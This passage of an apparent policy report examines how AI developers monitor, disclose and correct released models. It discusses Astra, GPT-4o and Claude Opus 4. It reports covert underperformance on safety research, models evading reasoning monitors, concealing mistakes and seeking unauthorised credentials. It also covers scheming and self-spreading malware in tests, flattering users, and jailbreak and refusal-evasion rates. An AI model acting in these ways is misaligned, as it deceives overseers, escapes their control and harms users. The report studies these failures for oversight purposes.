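Monitors that read a model's reasoning may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information as it reasoned, and that it sometimes evaded its monitors when told to in tests. OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from such deliberate tests, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. But when Astra does misbehave after release, the developer is less likely to notice.

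*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, reports that Astra covertly did worse work on some of OpenAI's own safety research and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

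Deliberately poor work is hard to catch one conversation at a time because it can look like an honest failure. The gap in performance was clear only when OpenAI compared averages over many similar tasks. A customer with one disappointing result could not make that comparison, so user reports wouldn't have revealed the gap.

### When outsiders find out first

Monitoring can also detect problems that the public doesn't learn about. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed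 the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to tell anyone. The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit either category well. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

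OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure on 16 September and disclosed six more incidents with it. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to the public internet and passed messages between training environments that should have been isolated. Under the procedure, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks.

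| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Later, possibly after an initial notice |

The first two deadlines are short, and publishing six embarrassing cases at once is a good start. But the cases that matter most to outsiders are likely to involve third parties, as the Hugging Face attack did, and those go on the slowest track. OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and legal and security obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal only to its senior leaders. A publication deadline also does not speed up detection. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it.

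Developers also publish reports on the misuse they have caught and stopped. These show what attackers are trying, but the totals are hard to interpret without knowing what share of misuse the developer catches. Suppose a company catches 100 cases one year and 200 the next. If each case had a 5% chance of being caught in the first year, there were probably about 2,000 cases. If better monitoring raised that chance to 20% in the second year, there were probably about 1,000. Misuse has halved, but a reader who sees only the totals will think it has doubled.

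### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer can change a hosted model's filters, its hidden instructions or the model itself without changing its name. The system card published at launch may then describe a system that nobody can use any more, and the current version may fail a criterion that the original met.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what outsiders could learn about model versions and changes to them. It scored nine companies that offer their own models through a programming interface, using 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and links between safety tests and particular versions. One researcher scored the companies from public documents and ordinary use of the interfaces, collecting more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author audited whether the evidence justified the scores. When every company scored zero on a question,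 the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

| What the company offers | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Safety results with figures | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation on how to keep using one fixed version | 5 |
| A central list of the version behind each general model name | 2 |
| A way to confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety tests | 0 |

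The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI got the most points, 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. Meta came last with 8. Two questions didn't apply to Cohere, so it earned a slightly larger share of its possible points than OpenAI did.

The zero in the last row is the most important result, and it doesn't depend on how one researcher weighed a borderline answer. It means that outsiders would have no direct way to rule out that a company had secretly swapped a safe model for a dangerous one. It isn't evidence that any company did so, because Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose and could not see internal changes. Independent tests could give some indirect evidence of a swap, but six of the nine companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in ways that may discourage it.

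Some companies keep public records of changes. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has upgraded the model behind that name several times. Its change log records at least one of those upgrades. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of revisions in Astra's system card. One entry, from 22 September, corrects health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. Readers can use the list to see when the document changed, but a full log would also record changes to the filters and instructions around the model.

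Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a developer to disclose a change or repeat its tests when the system gains new capabilities, its behaviour drifts or the developer replaces an important component. They also want legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. Outsiders can check for changes more easily in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because anyone with a copy can confirm that it matches the published file, and the developer can't change that copy remotely.

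*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, found the same weakness in what companies reveal after release. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models, including, for the first time, indicators specifically about monitoring. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six with some help from AI agents.

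The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects this has. The two averages are hard to compare because the indicators changed and new companies were added. But several companies that appeared in both years had large drops, including OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29, and some had stopped publishing information they used to provide.

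The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its monitors catch more than Anthropic's do. The index also predates the incident reports of 2026, which would probably improve some companies' monitoring scores. Anthropic's disclosures satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI's did, and one of those two concerned its programme for rewarding outsiders who find flaws in its AI.

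### Evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators with access to a company's transcripts and employees can check much that published documents can't prove. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four cybersecurity incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information.

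Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (an AI research organisation) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). They will assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, among other things.

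| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed for each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Veto or delay | Anthropic cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. On paper, METR has a stronger position at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI, because OpenAI could treat a great deal as "confidential". How each company uses its power to redact will matter more than the wording of the terms. Evaluators could help by stating how much a company removed and whether the missing text would change a reader's conclusion.

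An inside evaluator could also measure r, the share of cases that the monitors catch, by planting 100 known cases in the traffic and counting how many they catch. If the monitors caught 50, the true rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. Outsiders need this number most and almost never get it, but the company could publish the range without revealing how its monitors work.

The companies still choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. METR also works with both, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessments of two leading developers.

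### What openness adds

Disclosure allows outsiders to check a company's claims. Anthropic said that its models' actions on real websites had minimal impact. In the Philadelphia case, the police knew to look in their own records only because of the disclosure, and they confirmed that the tip had gone no further.

Disclosure also warns other developers. The review that uncovered Anthropic's first three break-ins began just after OpenAI's July disclosure, and staff found the fourth while preparing records for METR. These are probably the best examples so far of how transparency improves detection.

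Disclosure can't reduce the risk on its own. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30%. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments explain some of the improvement, and publishing the 30% figure won't lower it further.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. People talk to chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and any records a company keeps can leak or end up in court. Automated classifiers intrude less than human reviewers, since they can scan a conversation and keep nothing unless they flag it. But a developer that deletes everything immediately can't detect an attack spread over several weeks.

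A reasonable compromise is for staff to read only flagged conversations and a small random sample, and for the company to delete the rest on a fixed schedule and log every time someone opens a conversation. Monitoring transparency also includes telling users about these rules, because they can't object to a practice they don't know about. Public reports can mostly use totals, which don't reveal anyone's conversations as long as the groups are not too small.

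Publishing what monitoring found can also create security risks. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That makes sense while the weaknesses exist, but a company could publish more once the organisations have fixed them. The company should keep its exact detection rules private, because attackers could use them to avoid detection.

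Coverage figures are harder to publish safely, because an attacker who learned that the chance of detection was only 5% might feel encouraged. A developer could give the exact number to a regulator or an inside evaluator and publish a rough range, along with how long it usually takes to find a problem.

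## When a system has to go back to design and mitigation

Finding a fault after release helps only if the developer can still do something about it. A developer that hosts its own model can change the filters, return to an older version or cut off access. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one.

The invented model gives a sense of the difference. Its safeguards stop 95% of attacks when the criterion was 99%, and the shortfall causes 0.8 extra expected harms for every year that the faulty version stays in use:

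hosted model, fixed or withdrawn after ten weeks: 0.8 × 10/52 ≈ 0.15 extra harms

open-weight model, in use for three years: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 extra harms

The same shortfall causes about 16 times as much harm when the developer can't correct it, and the estimates for both cases may be too low. Anthropic took more than ten weeks just to find the false police tip in its own test logs, and after finding a problem, a developer still has to build a fix. With open weights, users can also remove the filters, which in the earlier example raised the total to 10 harms a year, or about 29 more over three years than the criterion allows.

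Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because withdrawing the model can't take back stolen weights or an exploit that an attacker already has. If nobody notices the fault for three years, the hosted model also causes 2.4 extra harms.

### When waiting wins

Fixing the fault before launch deprives users of the model in the meantime. To compare that loss with the risk, the developer has to count benefits in the same unit as harms. If harms are counted in deaths, for example, the benefits might be deaths that the model helps doctors prevent.

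Suppose the developer hosts the model and the repair takes ten weeks, whether staff do it before or after launch. Releasing now adds ten weeks of benefits and ten weeks of residual risk at 1.0 harm a year. All of that risk counts, including the 0.2 that the criterion allows, because an unreleased model would cause none of it. After the repair, both choices have the same benefits and risks. Waiting is therefore better if one harm outweighs a year of benefits.

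The case for waiting is stronger if the repair would take longer after launch or would never reach the copies in use. Each row below shows the harms from releasing now and from waiting, counted up to the same date.

| Type of release | Harms if released now | Harms if repaired first, in ten weeks | Waiting wins if a year's benefits are worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, repaired ten weeks after launch | 0.19 | 0 | 1.0 harm |
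| Hosted, repaired a year after launch | 1.00 | 0.16 | 4.4 harms |
| Open weights, used for three years | 3.00 | 0.56 | 12.7 harms |

The middle row is quite plausible, because staff who could finish a repair in ten weeks when a model's launch depends on it may take a year once customers are already using the model.

Long repairs and competition both weaken the case for waiting. If repairing the system before release took a year, the open-weight figure would fall from 12.7 to 2.6. If 30 of the 50 successful attackers could get the same help from a rival, waiting would prevent only 0.4 harms a year, and the figure in the first row would fall to 0.4. A developer can't estimate most of these numbers well, but it knows whether it will be able to replace the faulty version.

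### Five conditions that favour a return to design

Supporters of a hard gate accept all five conditions below but don't need them, because they would send back any system that misses a criterion. The conditions matter more to people who hold the other two views.

| Condition | Weighing benefits or rivals' risks | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can fix the fault at reasonable cost | Accepts it when weighing benefits, but may not if rivals would release anyway | Accepts it for wider release, though limited use may continue during the repair |
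| Severe harm could happen before anyone notices | Accepts it if the expected harm outweighs the benefits | Accepts it, because each stage depends on noticing problems |
| The people at risk can't act on a warning | Counts the harm to them, but gives them no veto | Accepts it in part, and may have a public body test on their behalf |
| The developer can't withdraw the release | Accepts it unless an equally capable open-weight model is already in use | Accepts it |
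| The failed criterion concerns a safeguard or monitor that the release relies on | Should accept it | Should accept it |

The cost of a fix is the most practical test of whether a system has to go back to design and mitigation, and it matches the rule for medical devices that a manufacturer must reduce a risk where practicable before weighing it against benefits. But the team that wants to launch usually estimates that cost and can easily overestimate it. A high cost doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable, either.

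The usual plan of releasing a system and monitoring it fails if severe harm happens before anyone notices. With the 5% chance of catching each case used earlier, a developer will probably miss the one attack that causes such harm. But someone can imagine an undetected catastrophe for almost any capable model, so this condition for returning to design and mitigation is more useful if the developer has measured how often its monitors catch planted cases and how quickly staff respond.

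The weakest of the five tests is whether people can act on a warning. Hardly anyone can protect themselves against a stranger's misuse of a model, so applying this test strictly would stop nearly every release of a capable system, including many that few people object to. The test works better as a limit on what the developer can claim. For example, if a hospital can do nothing with a published warning, the developer shouldn't count that warning as reducing the risk to the hospital.

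The ability to withdraw a release is a better test because outsiders can check it in advance. This ability is also a matter of degree, since a hosted model that many hospitals depend on is harder to withdraw than one with 50 users.

People who hold any of the three views have reason to accept the last condition. Suppose the invented model's developer defends its 95% result by promising that a monitor will suspend attackers after their first success. If the monitor has failed its own test, the developer no longer has a sound estimate of residual risk to weigh against the benefits. A staged release would have the same problem, because the developer relies on the monitor to know when to stop. If the monitor falls only slightly short, catching 75% of cases instead of 80%, the developer can recalculate the risk and may not have to go back to design and mitigation. The system does have to go back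 if the shortfall is large or nobody knows its size.

### GPT-4o: testers' doubts and a quick rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company later acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In an account published a week after the release, OpenAI said that its automated tests had looked good and that people who compared the update with the old version had seemed to like it. But some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their doubts. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

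The comparison that reassured OpenAI was a poor check for this fault. Staff had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped make the model more flattering. Because the comparison also relied on whether users liked the model, it could favour the flattery that needed correcting.

OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At a rate of 0.8 extra harms a year, four days of exposure would cause fewer than 0.01. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and those in distress may have been the least able to recognise bad advice. The rollback was quick because many users could see the fault and the old version was ready. Neither would help much with a hidden flaw in a weapons filter.

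OpenAI then promised that staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even without a precise measurement. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. Under these rules, testers' doubts can outweigh good scores. But the rules don't specify how strong the doubts must be, so an outsider still can't tell when a launch should stop.

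### Claude Opus 4: advice against an early version

Anthropic's case is more encouraging because the warning came before release. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised against releasing that version, even within Anthropic.

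The tests put the model in extreme situations, and Apollo thought the model's attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and blamed much of the problem on how readily the model followed harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. It found that staff had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. Anthropic retrained the model and released a later version on 22 May 2025.

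Here the fault had a known cause and was fairly easy to fix, so even someone who strongly values early release would have little reason to object to more training. The evidence that the fix worked is less satisfactory, because Anthropic relied mainly on its own tests of the final model, and its system card didn't include a repeat of Apollo's tests on that version. When an outside evaluator's findings lead a developer to rework a model, the same evaluator should test the new version before release.

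### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's delay of Astra is the largest of the three cases. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

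| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Published details of the training pause and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
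| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited group, with paying customers to follow within days |

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. She also notes that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face attack, which made it hard to say whether the new protections were adequate.

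Staff used the time to separate risky training work from the internet and other internal networks, and to extend monitoring to previously unmonitored training runs. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face had lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

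The policy requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out adequate safeguards. What happened in August was less strict. OpenAI stopped the work that broke its new security rules but continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It then confirmed the Critical rating in the same announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient, so it never had to operate with a confirmed Critical model and safeguards it considered inadequate. OpenAI was sensible to take the possibility of a Critical rating seriously before it was certain, but the episode provides little evidence of whether the company would accept a long halt.

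### What the delay improved

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards against attackers using the model and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The company trained Astra to refuse more attacks, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and added a monitor that can stop a task. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for vetted defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

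OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the surrounding filters.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak attempts seeking help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round other warnings and barriers | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55% | 0% |

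In the jailbreak test, 8.5% of the attempts got past Astra, compared with 41% for Sol. The comparison overstates the improvement because other AI systems had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking system that it had not used in Astra's training, so the model had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

A real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. For Sol, the chance would be over 99%. The filters should lower both numbers. Four private companies attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated attackers, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, found new jailbreaks that helped with exploits, and staff then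 added protections against them.

Restricting access measurably hindered legitimate defensive work. On a test of such work, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of the tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems. Vetted access allows more of this work without giving every attacker the same tools.

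### What critics said remained

Critics focused on whether OpenAI could tell if Astra was misbehaving. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because its written reasoning revealed less (see the previous section). Transformer, a publication about AI, called the launch irresponsible and quoted OpenAI's admission in the system card that if Astra deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that monitoring a model's written reasoning "has no good substitute now".

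OpenAI replied that good alignment was its main protection and that monitoring was an additional layer. Many highly destructive actions would also be visible in the model's behaviour, whatever it wrote in its reasoning. This is a reasonable defence against an open cyberattack, but a much weaker one against poor work that looks like an honest mistake.

The evidence of good alignment was also less reliable because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Rates of specific misbehaviour fell from high to almost zero, which suggested to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Transformer, that OpenAI had patched individual problems without fixing their cause. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that a drop of 50% to 75% would have been more reassuring, because a drop to zero might mean that the model had learned when it would be caught.

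That argument can go too far, since a developer that really fixed the fault would also get a zero. OpenAI built the test with the automated reviewer after Astra had finished training, so staff could not have trained the model on it. But Astra attacked outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so the clean results did not hold in every similar situation.

Astra therefore partly met the condition about relying on a weakened safeguard. Losing monitoring made OpenAI rely more on the model's alignment, which was harder to establish because the model was aware of tests. OpenAI later found that Astra had covertly done worse work on safety research, which the monitors mostly missed. That finding supports the critics here but doesn't show that the cyber safeguards failed.

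A longer delay might not have solved the monitoring problem, because OpenAI didn't know its cause. OpenAI would have done better to set a minimum level of monitorability before testing, then restrict the kinds of work where covert failure is hardest to detect, including safety research within the company. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised at the launch to withhold further scaling if monitoring got worse "beyond a certain level", but, as Transformer noted, nobody outside the company could tell what that level was.

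The LessWrong review also doubted the value of short pauses. OpenAI had disclosed that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, was achieving unprecedented results, and the review calculated that OpenAI had put it on a major mathematical problem after only four days. If a new generation takes days to train, a two-week pause matters mainly for the protections that staff build during it, and those have to be ready before the next model needs them.

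### Who can order a correction or recall

In all three cases, the developer decided whether to go back and when the repair was good enough. The EU AI Act lets officials make some of those decisions. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern.

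The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. A company that ignores a required measure faces the fines described earlier. By early December, the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic but had gone no further.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. Once the postponed requirements apply, a provider that has reason to think its system does not meet them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. National authorities can order similar steps, normally with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. They can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

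The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do not give officials the power to order a developer to correct, withdraw or recall a model that is too risky. They mostly penalize developers for failing to file reports, making false statements and, in California, not following their own published frameworks.

State officials can still sue under older laws, as California has done against OpenAI. But California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, so lawsuits are a slow way to correct a fault. If the invented model kept running throughout a six-month case, the shortfall would be expected to cause 0.4 more harms.

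The US government's June order, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worked much faster. But it restricted who could use the models without specifying what Anthropic had to fix. Members of Congress have since sought a more direct power. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) described growing efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

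None of these powers can fully recall an open-weight model. A regulator could order the developer and the main hosting sites to stop distributing it, which would slow its spread, but copies on private computers would keep working. To prevent the 2.4 extra harms, an official has to act before the weights are public, but the EU Code of Practice allows the developer to submit its Model Report as late as the day of release.
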